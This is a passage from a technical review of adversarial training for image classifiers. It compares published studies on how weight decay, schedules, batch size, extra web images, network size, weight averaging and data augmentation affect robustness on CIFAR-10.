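| Warm-up of the perturbation limit | −0.03 to −0.34 | −0.13 to −0.49 | not tested |
| Label smoothing | +0.25 to +0.73 | +0.51 to +0.81 | −0.54 to +0.45 |
| Batch normalisation in evaluation mode | +0.24 | −0.26 | not tested |
| Nesterov momentum | −0.29 | −0.26 | used throughout |
| Adam optimiser | −4.47 | −5.67 | not tested |
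| Weaker training attack | −1.91 to −2.55 | −2.00 to −2.75 | −2.89 (four steps) |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | not tested | not tested | −3.31 |

Warm-up raises a setting gradually from zero over the first 10 to 20 epochs. Neither form of warm-up helped. All twelve scores fell slightly below their baselines, but there were only two baseline runs, each compared with six scores, so the pattern could be explained by two baselines that scored high by chance.

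Label smoothing trains the network toward less than full confidence. With a smoothing strength γ and ten classes, the target probability for the correct class falls from 1 to 1 − 0.9γ, and each wrong class gets 0.1γ. Pang and colleagues recommend a moderate amount because every strength from 0.1 to 0.4 beat the baseline on both networks. The largest gain was 0.81 points, which is suggestive but not conclusive for single runs. Gowal and colleagues found no pattern, with scores rising at strengths of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2 and falling at 0.01 and 0.1.

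Label smoothing changes the network's confidence, so it could also cause gradient masking. Pang and colleagues therefore ran 1,000-step PGD attacks on ResNet-18. The gain from label smoothing at a strength of 0.2 was about 0.6 points when the attack used cross-entropy and 0.35 points when it used a margin between class scores. Both studies are compatible with a small real benefit, perhaps half a point, or with none.

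Batch normalisation rescales signals inside the network using their mean and variance. In training mode it computes these from the current batch, and in evaluation mode it uses stored running averages. Adversarial training also needs a mode for the attack, which runs images through the network. In training mode, each of the ten attack steps updates the running averages with intermediate adversarial images, which can distort the averages used at test time.

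On six networks, using evaluation mode during the attack changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.34 and +0.24 points, but raised clean accuracy by 0.89 to 1.91 points. Any one of these rises could be noise, since clean accuracy across DeepMind's ten baseline runs had a standard deviation of 1.20 points, but noise is less likely to explain a rise on all six networks, each with its own baseline. Evaluation mode is therefore a sensible default for clean accuracy.

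Combining the small improvements does not produce a large one. On WRN-34-10, Pang and colleagues combined label smoothing with a smooth activation function and reached 53.01%, compared with 53.00% for label smoothing alone. The best combination on WRN-34-20 was 0.40 points above the default.

### Settings that reduce robustness

A weaker training attack raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness, and a weak test understates that loss. Pang and colleagues tried a rule from friendly adversarial training, a 2020 method, that stops the attack soon after the network misclassifies the image. Clean accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.0 points on ResNet-18 and by 2.2 to 2.7 on WRN-34-10. Robust accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.1 points under PGD-10, but by 1.9 to 2.8 under AutoAttack. DeepMind saw the same tradeoff when it trained with four larger attack steps instead of ten. Clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 87.98%,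 and robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 47.91%. Pang and colleagues still label the stopping rule as useful in their code notes, though they warn about strong attacks.

The choice of optimiser is insignificant only among variants of SGD, despite the broader claim in the same notes. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, lost 4.5 to 5.7 points, and AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, lost 6.1 to 6.4. Pang and colleagues tested both at only one initial learning rate, 0.0001, so these drops do not prove that either optimiser is unsuited to adversarial training. If AdamW also used the default weight decay of 0.0005, the decay would have shrunk the parameters by only about 0.2% over the run. The AdamW drop may therefore be largely another effect of training with almost no weight decay.

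Gowal and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules. Their standard schedule, which drops the rate suddenly halfway and three-quarters of the way through 200 epochs, scored 50.80%. A cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly to zero, scored 47.49%, and an exponential one scored 47.73%. Both gaps are far outside the noise and agree with the lower peaks that Rice and colleagues found for smooth schedules. With 500,000 extra photographs, however, the cosine schedule scored only 0.54 points lower than the standard one, and on a much larger network with weight averaging it scored 0.24 points higher.

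Training length mattered less than the shape of the schedule if training was long enough. The same WRN-28-10 scored 47.25% after 50 epochs, 49.89% after 100, 50.80% after 200 and 50.16% after 400.

The cost of the cosine schedule puts a later proposal about weight decay in a different light. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, replaced the fixed λ with one that changes at every step:

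λₜ = c · ‖∇L‖ / ‖w‖

Here ‖∇L‖ is the length of the loss gradient, ‖w‖ is the length of the parameter vector, and c is a constant to tune. The rule keeps the size of the weight-decay term proportional to the size of the loss gradient. On WRN-28-10, the best fixed weight decay in the grid (0.00089) gave 45.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the adaptive rule gave 50.03%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.31% to 87.08%.

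Adaptive weight decay gained 4.84 points over a tuned fixed value, but all of these runs used a cosine schedule, a seven-step training attack, and only 90% of the training images. DeepMind's baseline reached 50.80% on the same type of network with a fixed weight decay and sudden drops in the learning rate. Adaptive weight decay may therefore mostly repair a weakness of the cosine schedule. To show a benefit beyond that, it would have to beat a fixed value under the better schedule, the one with sudden drops.

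Ghiasi and colleagues also found in their grid searches that the best fixed weight decay varied by a factor of 10,000 across datasets. It was 0.0000005 on SVHN, 0.0005 on CIFAR-100 and 0.005 on a dataset of flower photographs.

### Where the two studies disagree

Pang and colleagues and DeepMind both released studies in October 2020, and both chose 0.0005 as the best weight decay. They disagree sharply about how much harm lower values do.

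| Weight decay | Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not tested | 45.74% |
| 0.00005 | not reported | 49.34% |
| 0.0001 | 46.43% | 50.72% |
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | not tested |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 50.80% |
| 0.001 | not reported | 50.44% |
| 0.005 | not reported | 47.61% |

Lowering weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduces robust accuracy by 5.76 points in Pang and colleagues' study but by only 0.08 points in Gowal and colleagues' study. The first drop is larger than the 5.06 points that Gowal and colleagues lose by removing weight decay altogether. Noise cannot explain the 5.68-point difference between the two studies.

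Pang and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on WRN-34-10, reporting accuracy only under PGD-10. At a fixed learning rate of 0.1, increasing the batch size from 128 to 256 lowered accuracy by 3.70 points, and increasing it to 512 lowered accuracy by 6.43. When they raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, the drops shrank to 0.51 and 1.11 points.

DeepMind's rule raises the learning rate only for batches above 256, so its runs with batches of 128 and 256 images also share a learning rate of 0.1. They scored nearly the same, 50.80% and 50.74%. Batches of 512, with a learning rate of 0.2, gained 0.88 points, and batches of 1,024 lost 0.20. The gain at 512 is borderline evidence. It is measured against the mean of ten baseline runs, but it came from testing several sizes.

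These two disagreements may have a single cause. The total pull towards zero depends on the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps. A larger batch means fewer steps per epoch, so doubling the batch at a fixed learning rate halves the total pull, just as halving λ would. Putting the WRN-34-10 runs of Pang and colleagues in order of this total gives a regular pattern:

| Change from the default | Total pull, relative to the default | Change under PGD-10 |
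|---|---|---|
| Batch of 256, same learning rate | 0.5 | −3.70 |
| Weight decay of 0.0002 | 0.4 | −4.52 |
| Batch of 512, same learning rate | 0.25 | −6.43 |
| Weight decay of 0.0001 | 0.2 | −7.15 |

Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.2 points of the default in all four runs. Scaling the learning rate with the batch restores the total pull of weight decay, which would explain why it restores most of the robustness. This pattern rests on only four runs and doesn't hold for batches of 64, which lost about 1.8 points whether or not the learning rate was scaled. Still, it suggests that the networks of Pang and colleagues depended heavily on this pull and that DeepMind's, for some reason, did not.

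A likely reason is that DeepMind's networks overfitted later. Rice and colleagues used a nearly identical schedule and saw robust accuracy peak halfway through training, just after the first drop in the learning rate. Gowal and colleagues report that it peaked after 75 of 90 minutes, which was after the second drop. If something in their setup already limited overfitting, extra weight decay had less overfitting to prevent.

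Neither study identifies what that something is. The networks are similar, and Pang and colleagues found that the type of momentum hardly matters. One candidate is the way DeepMind split each batch of 128 over 32 cores. If each core computed its own batch normalisation statistics, it used only four images, and the resulting noise would itself discourage overfitting. Running both weight decays in both codebases while changing the remaining settings one by one would settle this, but nobody has published that experiment.

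The disagreement matters less to practitioners than to researchers. A weight decay of 0.0005 was the best or close to the best in both studies, and the value Ghiasi and colleagues tuned on CIFAR-10 is less than twice as large. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) still trains its robust ResNet-18 models with SGD, a weight decay of 0.0005 and 110 epochs, though it lowers the learning rate earlier. For researchers, however, the same low weight decay could weaken a baseline by almost six points in one codebase without harming it in another.

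### Tricks for single-step training

Single-step adversarial training replaces PGD-10 with one large step and saves most of the computation, but it is prone to catastrophic overfitting. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, adopted the default settings of Pang and colleagues and looked for simple changes that prevent the collapse. (FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the one-step attack.) Several worked on their own:

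- hiding at least 30% of the pixels when computing the attack
- moving the first layer's filter two pixels at a time instead of one
- using a smooth activation function
- penalising the weights of the first layer

Hiding the same pixels of an image in every epoch also worked, as long as they made up at least 40% of the image. This contradicts the earlier belief that single-step training needs fresh randomness at each step.

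The best combination, the larger filter step with a smooth activation, reached 46.4% under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 variant, compared with 48.2% for training with PGD-10. On WRN-34-10 it reached 47.3%, compared with 52.2% for PGD-10. The tricks make single-step training stable, but it is still less robust than PGD-10 training, by about two points on the smaller network and about five on the larger one. An older remedy, which starts the attack from random noise, fell to 0% on the larger network.

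### Settings depend on the attacker

The case for a weight decay of 0.0005 assumes an attacker who knows the network completely. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied two weaker kinds of attacker, using networks trained on ordinary images. A transfer attacker builds adversarial examples on substitute networks, hoping they also fool the target. A query attacker sends altered images to the target and learns from its outputs, with up to 500 queries per image in this study.

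The best settings against transfer attacks were the opposite of the best settings against query attacks. For a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 48%, but reduced it under the query attack from 26% to 13% and reduced clean accuracy from 95% to 83%. Similarly, lower weight decay helped against transfer attacks while higher weight decay helped against query attacks, most clearly in ensembles whose members each trained on a different part of the data.

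Zimmer and Karame attribute the effects of learning rate and weight decay to smoothness. Raising either makes the loss change more gradually with the image, so a query attack has to alter the image more. But the substitute networks, trained with default settings, are also smooth, and attacks transfer more easily between similar networks.

These results do not make tuning a substitute for adversarial training. The best single network from a joint search over all four settings reached 51% under transfer and 30% under queries, while an adversarially trained network scored 18 points higher under transfer and 38 points higher under queries. The results also do not show how the settings of adversarial training should change for these attackers, because the tuned networks were not trained on adversarial images.

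Two other studies of adversarial training also argue against copying settings from elsewhere. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that no single choice of settings works everywhere. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (2023) examined training that starts with ordinary images and then switches to adversarial ones. Choosing the learning rate, batch size and momentum separately for the second phase cut the error under attack by up to 43% compared with using the same values in both phases.

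## DeepMind's study of 150 robust models

Gowal and colleagues, who found TRADES about one point better than plain adversarial training, also varied almost every other ingredient in the same study. They trained more than 150 robust models, most of which differed from a common baseline by one change. Extra training images helped far more than anything else, followed by network size. No other change improved on the baseline by much more than 1.5 points.

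### One baseline, two data settings

The baseline is plain adversarial training of WRN-28-10 with PGD-10. Gowal and colleagues ran most experiments in two data settings. One uses only the CIFAR-10 training images, in batches of 128 for 200 epochs. The other adds 500,000 web photographs with machine-assigned labels and trains for 19,500 steps, with 512 original and 512 extra images in each batch. This counts as 400 epochs of 50,000 images each.

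For each change, the researchers kept the better of two runs, using a 40-step PGD attack to choose checkpoints and AA+MT for the final score. The two baselines are means of ten runs: 50.80% without the extra images and 58.41 ± 0.25% with them. Comparing the better of two runs with a mean slightly favours the change, but even a perfect choice between two such runs would add only 0.13 points on average. The noise thresholds therefore stay at about 0.5 points for comparing a changed model with the baseline and one point for comparing two changed models.

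The table shows the best result for each helpful change, sorted by the larger of its two effects.

| Change to the baseline | Without extra images | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 extra web images | +7.61 | already included |
| WRN-46-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | +2.44 | +2.73 |
| Weight averaging | +1.51 | +0.73 |
| SiLU (Swish) activation instead of ReLU | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| TRADES | +1.11 | +1.04 |
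| Training limit of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 | +1.01 | +0.36 |
| Original and extra images in a ratio of 3:7 instead of 1:1 | does not apply | +0.95 |
| A new selection of 500,000 web images | does not apply | +0.71 |
| 16 attack steps instead of 10 | +0.51 | +0.46 |

The paper's text and tables differ slightly in a few places. For training without extra images, the text reports gains of 1.41 points from weight averaging and 0.8 from SiLU, while the tables give 1.51 and 0.60. The tables are more reliable because they list the underlying scores.

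### Half a million web images

The extra images come from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Their source was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79.3 million small pictures from search engines. CIFAR-10 is itself a hand-labelled subset of that collection, but most of the other pictures show something outside its ten classes. Carmon and colleagues selected suitable ones in four steps:

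1. Train a classifier on the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus an eleventh class, made up of a million random pictures whose search keywords do not occur in CIFAR-10.
2. Remove every picture that closely resembles a CIFAR-10 test image, which leaves 65.8 million.
3. For each of the ten classes, keep the 50,000 pictures that the classifier assigns to it most confidently.
4. Label the chosen pictures with a second classifier, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% accurate on its test images.

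Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90 to 95% of the pictures are relevant, but many pictures labeled as frogs or deer show something else.

With these images, the baseline's robust accuracy rises from 50.80% to 58.41%, and its clean accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93%. The two baselines also differ in batch size and training length, but other runs in the study allow closer comparisons.

| What the two runs share | Without extra images | With extra images | Gain |
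|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard settings for each) | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.61 |
| Batches of 128 | 50.80% | 56.71% | 5.91 |
| Batches of 1,024 | 50.60% | 58.41% | 7.81 |
| 200 epochs | 50.80% | 57.37% | 6.57 |
| 400 epochs | 50.16% | 58.41% | 8.25 |

The extra images add between six and eight points, however the settings are matched. Carmon and colleagues found a similar gain with TRADES. Their WRN-28-10 trained with the extra images scored 62.5% under a tuned PGD attack. A network of the same size, trained without them and with early stopping, scored 54.1%.

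Machine-assigned labels lowered robust accuracy surprisingly little compared with true ones. Carmon and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers that includes 531,000 additional labelled images. With perturbations limited to 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the additional images, 86.0% with machine-assigned labels and 86.4% with the true ones.

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues trained networks on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 16,000 more with deliberately introduced label errors. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 1% to 20%. With half the labels wrong, it fell by less than ten points and was still 8.0 points higher than that of the best network trained without the 16,000 images. Their explanation is that robust training fails mainly because predictions change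 under attack, not because the network misclassifies unaltered images, so training on an image with a wrong label can still help the network keep its prediction stable.

But stability cannot be the whole explanation. Carmon and colleagues also tried using the extra images only in the TRADES penalty for unstable predictions, which needs no labels. That version reached 56.5%, compared with 62.5% with machine-assigned labels and 55.4% for the published TRADES model. This suggests that the network learns a great deal from the machine-assigned labels, even though they may contain errors.

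To allow for those errors, Gowal and colleagues softened the labels of the extra images, using label smoothing at five strengths. Every score was between 0.31 and 0.76 points below the baseline.

### When more images stopped helping

Uesato and colleagues had found that adding too many web images can lower robustness. Their WRN-34-8 reached 52.64% accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack with 100,000 extra images, 53.35% with 200,000 and only 48.99% with 500,000. They attributed the drop to off-topic images, since a larger selection must include images the classifier is less sure about.

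To test this, Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection with their own classifier and took the top 200,000, 500,000 and 1 million pictures, so each larger set contains the smaller ones.

| Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 from Carmon and colleagues | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 200,000, new selection | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000, new selection | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1 million, new selection | 91.00% | 58.89% |

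Increasing the set from 200,000 to 500,000 images raised the score by 1.83 points, the opposite of the earlier result. Doubling it to one million lowered the score by 0.23 points. Gowal and colleagues call this step detrimental, but a difference that small is well within noise. The table is stronger evidence that the gain levels off than that the last 500,000 images were harmful.

Relevance is probably part of the reason. Carmon and colleagues mixed their selection with random pictures from the same collection, keeping the total at 500,000, and trained a small network on each mixture. Random pictures alone gave almost no gain. Robust accuracy rose with the share of relevant pictures, and a mixture with about 80% relevant pictures did nearly as well as the full selection.

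They also derived the cost of irrelevant data in a simplified problem with two classes, each a cloud of normally distributed points. Self-training reaches a robust error of at most 0.1% if the number of unlabelled examples ñ satisfies

ñ ≥ 288 · (ε² / α²) · √(n₀ · d)

where ε is the attack limit, α is the share of relevant examples, d is the number of values per example and n₀ is the number of labelled examples. Because α enters as a square, a set that is only half relevant must be four times as large. Doubling a set therefore helps in this model only if the relevant share falls by less than about 29%. Real photographs are far more complicated, but the formula shows how a larger and less relevant set can end up no better than a smaller one.

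The weight given to the extra images matters too. In the standard setting, half of every batch comes from CIFAR-10, so the network sees each original image ten times as often as each extra one. Gowal and colleagues varied this share using the images from Carmon and colleagues:

| Original images in each batch | Views of each original image | Views of each extra image | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 360 | 4 | 51.79% |
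| 70% | 280 | 12 | 56.58% |
| 50% | 200 | 20 | 58.41% |
| 30% | 120 | 28 | 59.36% |
| 10% | 40 | 36 | 58.06% |

(The numbers of views follow from the 20 million images that the network processes in a full run.)

The best ratio, 3:7, gains 0.95 points over the even split. The original images have reliable labels and match the test set, which is a reason to show them more often. But repeating them hundreds of times gives the network more opportunity to memorise them, which may be why their best share is below one half.

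With 1 million images, the same 3:7 ratio adds 1.32 points, which would bring the largest set to about 60.2%. Gowal and colleagues do not report this ratio for their own set of 500,000 images. If that set gained the same 0.95 points as the set from Carmon and colleagues, it would reach about 60.1%. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that either size is better.

None of this explains why Uesato and colleagues lost more than four points at 500,000. They first discarded every picture whose search keyword did not match a CIFAR-10 class, so their top 50,000 per class came from a smaller pool and may have included less relevant pictures. Clean accuracy also dropped, from 85.85% to 78.34%, and they report that their networks underfitted the enlarged training sets. A network too small or too briefly trained for its data could show the same decline even if every picture were relevant.

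No one outside DeepMind can repeat the experiment with the new selection of images. DeepMind released the trained models but not the selection, because the collection it came from, 80 Million Tiny Images, had been taken offline. MIT had removed the collection by 1 July 2020 (The Next Web, *MIT removes huge dataset*), about three months before Gowal and colleagues published their study. It contained racist and sexist labels and pornographic pictures, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. Rahul Rade, who published *Adversarial Robustness*, an unofficial version of the training code, as imrahulr, tells users to expect about 0.5 points less with the older selection.

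### Deeper and wider networks

Gowal and colleagues trained twelve sizes of Wide ResNet in both data settings, varying depth and width independently. The table shows robust accuracy.

| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 | Width 10, extra images | Width 15, extra images | Width 20, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% | 51.79% | 51.78% | 58.41% | 59.81% | 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% | 51.12% | 52.91% | 58.52% | 59.61% | 60.90% |
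| 40 | 51.89% | 52.18% | 53.19% | 59.47% | 60.44% | 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% | 52.74% | 53.24% | 59.40% | 60.56% | 61.14% |

The largest network's robust accuracy is 2.44 points higher than the smallest's without the extra images and 2.73 points higher with them, but it has about seven times as many parameters. Its clean accuracy is also higher, by 2.37 and 1.15 points respectively.

For the same increase in parameters, adding depth improves robustness more than adding width. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 have about the same number of parameters and take about five hours each to train, yet the deeper network scores 0.96 points higher without the extra images and 0.66 higher with them. Either difference alone could be noise, but averages over the whole table show the same pattern. Going from 28 to 46 layers adds an average of 1.2 points without the extra images and 1.0 with them, while multiplying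 the number of parameters by about 1.8. Going from width 10 to width 20 adds 1.3 and 1.8 points but multiplies the parameters by four. Each doubling of the parameter count therefore adds between 1.2 and 1.4 points when it comes from depth and between 0.7 and 0.9 when it comes from width.

Uesato and colleagues had also found that deeper networks did better after they enlarged the training set. With 200,000 web images and a width of 8, their networks scored 53.35% at 34 layers, 55.04% at 70 and 56.30% at 106. This is consistent with the underfitting they reported, since a network that cannot fit its training images benefits most from extra capacity.

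Later work turned these observations into scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from network size and training set size. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) fitted them to Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters, trained on up to 100 million artificial images. With high-quality images, the optimal network size grew roughly as C^0.56 and the optimal dataset size as C^0.43, where C is the compute budget. With the poorest images the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so it was better to put more of the budget into the network and less into additional images. This agrees with DeepMind's finding that additional images help less when their quality is lower.

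Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that additional computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however large the network and dataset.

Whether data or network size matters more depends on the starting point. In DeepMind's study, using eleven times as many training images improved robustness about three times as much as using a network seven times larger. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found the reverse for 36 existing image models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. Attack success fell by an average of 3.2% for ten times the data and 13.4% for ten times the model size. Those models were trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, far more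 than CIFAR-10 offers. They also faced different attacks, such as masks and image corruptions, and differed from one another in many ways besides size, so the results are only loosely comparable with DeepMind's controlled runs.

### The strength of the training attack

More attack steps during training give a more robust network, with diminishing returns.

| Attack steps | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
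|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 76.64% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 92.34% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 91.80% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 90.99% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 90.73% | 58.87% |

Without extra images, going from four steps to eight adds 2.14 points (2.59 in the paper's text). Going from ten to 16 adds about half a point in each setting but takes roughly one and a half times as much computation, so ten steps is a reasonable compromise. The one-step networks have low clean accuracy as well as low robustness, possibly because catastrophic overfitting set in early and left only barely trained networks for checkpoint selection.

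Raising the perturbation limit during training strengthens the attack and takes less compute than adding steps. Plain adversarial training gets most of the benefit from a small increase. Without the extra images, a limit of 8.8/255 gave 51.65% robust accuracy.

The paper's appendix qualifies its claim that TRADES does not benefit in the same way. Without the extra images, raising the limit to 8.8/255 improved TRADES from 51.91% to 52.80%, a gain of 0.89 points, which is nearly as large as the gain for plain training. With the extra images, TRADES fell slightly, from 59.45% to 59.21%. TRADES may therefore benefit from a slightly larger limit when data are scarce, but the only evidence is one comparison, and its gain is below the one-point threshold.

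The loss that guides the training attack matters more than its limit. These are the results with the extra images:

| Loss guiding the attack | Plain, PGD-40 | Plain, AA+MT | TRADES, PGD-40 | TRADES, AA+MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.46% | 58.41% | 61.25% | 58.98% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 59.49% | 56.89% | 61.11% | 59.45% |
| Margin between class scores | 61.53% | 55.18% | 61.37% | 57.82% |

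With plain adversarial training, the margin loss gives 3.23 points lower accuracy under AA+MT than cross-entropy does, although it looks as good as any other choice under PGD-40. The gradient masking that it causes without extra images therefore persists with ten times as many images. TRADES reduces the problem but does not remove it.

The divergence attack probably hurts plain training for a different reason. It pushes the prediction away from the network's current answer rather than the correct one. If the current answer is wrong, the attack may push the prediction towards the correct class and make the training image easier to classify.

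### Training length

With the extra images, robust accuracy was 53.20% after 100 epochs, 57.37% after 200, 58.41% after 400 and 56.98% after 800. Without them, training for 200 epochs worked best. In both settings, the best run used each original image about 200 times.

The 1.43-point drop at 800 epochs shows that half a million extra images delay robust overfitting but do not prevent it. The drop occurred despite early stopping. In the longer run, the learning rate stays high for twice as many epochs, and the network may have memorised part of the training set before the rate is first reduced. Carmon and colleagues saw no overfitting with the same images, but their run processed a quarter as many images as DeepMind's 800-epoch run.

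### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's parameters, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Here θ stands for the current parameters and τ, the decay rate, is slightly below 1. Written out, the copy is a weighted sum of all past parameters:

θ′ = (1 − τ) · ( θₜ + τ θₜ₋₁ + τ² θₜ₋₂ + … )

With τ = 0.995, the newest parameters get a weight of 0.5%, and most of the weight falls on the last few hundred updates. Training continues from θ, and only the evaluation uses θ′. The method adds almost no computation because it needs no additional gradients.

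| Decay rate τ | Without extra images | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.95 | 50.46% | 58.12% |
| 0.975 | 50.65% | 58.37% |
| 0.99 | 51.37% | 58.69% |
| 0.995 | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| 0.9975 | 52.31% | 58.19% |
| 0.999 | 52.21% | 57.16% |

Without extra images, averaging improves the result by up to 1.51 points, more than TRADES adds. The three longest averages each gain at least 1.3 points, so the result does not depend on one lucky run. The evidence is weaker with the extra images, where the best gain is 0.73 points at a single decay rate and the longest average is 1.25 points worse than no averaging. The longest average may do worse because it includes parameters from earlier in training, when the network was less well trained, but the paper does not test this.

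Averaging also makes early stopping easier. The ordinary network is most robust only briefly, shortly after the second drop in the learning rate, so periodic checks can miss the peak. The averaged network stays near its peak robustness for about 25 epochs.

### The combined recipe

Gowal and colleagues then combined the most useful changes: TRADES, weight averaging with τ = 0.995, SiLU activations and a larger network, WRN-70-16. Without extra images, they used batches of 512 and the usual sudden drops in the learning rate. With extra images, they used the 3:7 ratio and a cosine schedule, which had worked slightly better on large networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack reached 57.20% without extra images and 65.88% with them, compared with previous bests of 53.74% and 59.53%.

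The same settings worked on other benchmarks without retuning. On CIFAR-100 with the extra images, robust accuracy rose from the previous best of 28.42% to 36.88%, although the earlier model was a much smaller ResNet-18. In a fairer comparison on SVHN, WRN-28-10 scored 56.83% under AA+MT with the new recipe and 50.08% with plain adversarial training and early stopping.

Much of the recipe was still in use in 2024. The best model from Bartoldson and colleagues, which reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack that year, used TRADES, ten attack steps, SiLU and weight averaging with τ = 0.995. It differed mainly in using more artificial images and more computation.

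Part of the 2020 record came from training a bigger network. The table separates out this effect by including results for the recipe on networks of the same size as the previous record holders.

| Setting | Previous best | New recipe, same network size | New recipe, WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra images | 53.74% (WRN-34-20) | 56.86% | 57.20% |
| With extra images | 59.53% (WRN-28-10) | 62.80% | 65.88% |

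At equal size, the gains are 3.12 points without the extra images and 3.27 with them. The largest network, WRN-70-16, gains 3.46 and 6.35 points respectively. Size accounts for nearly half of the improvement with extra images, because WRN-70-16 has more than seven times as many parameters as WRN-28-10. Without them, the comparison is with WRN-34-20, and size adds little because WRN-70-16 has only 1.4 times as many parameters.

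The new selection of web images explains another part of the gain. WRN-70-16 scored 65.06% under AA+MT with the older selection and 65.87% with the new one. If the 0.81-point difference also holds for WRN-28-10, the changes to training itself improved on the previous best by about 2.5 points.

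## Data augmentation with weight averaging

DeepMind's 2020 recipe for training without extra images kept the standard augmentation, Pad and Crop, because nobody had found a stronger one that helped. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues showed that stronger augmentation does help when training also uses weight averaging. On WRN-28-10, CutMix and averaging together gained almost four points, while CutMix alone gained nothing. Later experiments on a smaller network found no such interaction, and there are competing explanations for why averaging works.

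### Why augmentation seemed useless

Three studies from 2020 found no real gain from augmentation beyond Pad and Crop, even though training on altered copies of each image makes the images harder to memorise and should therefore limit robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues gained at most 0.4 points by adding Cutout or mixup to early stopping, and *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) also found no real benefit.

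Gowal and colleagues tried three automatic augmentation methods at their default settings, which suit ordinary training. AutoAugment applies combinations of colour and shape changes that a search algorithm selected. RandAugment draws such changes at random from a list, and AugMix blends several altered copies of an image.

| Augmentation | Without extra images | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Pad and Crop, mirror flips | 50.80% | 58.41% |
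| AutoAugment | 50.37% | 56.57% |
| AugMix | 50.12% | 56.62% |
| RandAugment | 47.37% | 52.48% |
| Strong random colour changes | 49.51% | 57.20% |

RandAugment lost 3.43 points without the extra images and 5.93 with them. The losses for AutoAugment and AugMix are close to noise in the first column but clear in the second. None of these runs used weight averaging.

### Cutout, MixUp and CutMix

Rebuffi and colleagues concentrated on three simpler augmentations:

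- Cutout fills a square of the image with the average colour of the dataset.
- MixUp blends two whole images, x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another. The label depends on area, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% ship gets 0.7 of the cat label and 0.3 of the ship label.

The augmentation comes before the attack. Pasting or blending afterwards would destroy much of the adversarial perturbation, and Rebuffi and colleagues found that that order worked significantly worse.

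Cutout and CutMix did best with large squares, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide image. MixUp did best when λ was usually close to 0 or 1, so most blends closely resembled one of the original images. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that robust training needs intact fine detail, which blending destroys throughout the image, while pasting preserves it within each piece.

CutMix images are also more varied. In an earlier version of the paper, Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images from each method and found each one's closest match among the training images, the test images and the other augmented images. The closest match was a training image for 96% of MixUp images, 94% of Cutout images and 84% of CutMix images.

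### Averaging as a committee of checkpoints

The idea of combining augmentation with averaging came from training runs with 500,000 extra photographs. In those runs, robust accuracy no longer fell late in training, and averaging the parameters still raised it. Rebuffi and colleagues concluded that averaging helps most when successive checkpoints stay equally robust.

Their explanation treats the averaged network as a committee. If the network's output f is nearly linear in its parameters over the range that the checkpoints cover, then

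f(x; Σ wₖθₖ) ≈ Σ wₖ f(x; θₖ)

where θₖ are the parameters at checkpoint k and wₖ is that checkpoint's weight in the average. The left side is the averaged network, and the right side is a committee that averages its members' predictions. A committee does better than its members if they are about equally good but err on different images. Robust overfitting adds worse members as training continues. An augmentation that prevents the decline could therefore make averaging more useful, even if it does not raise the best score of any single checkpoint.

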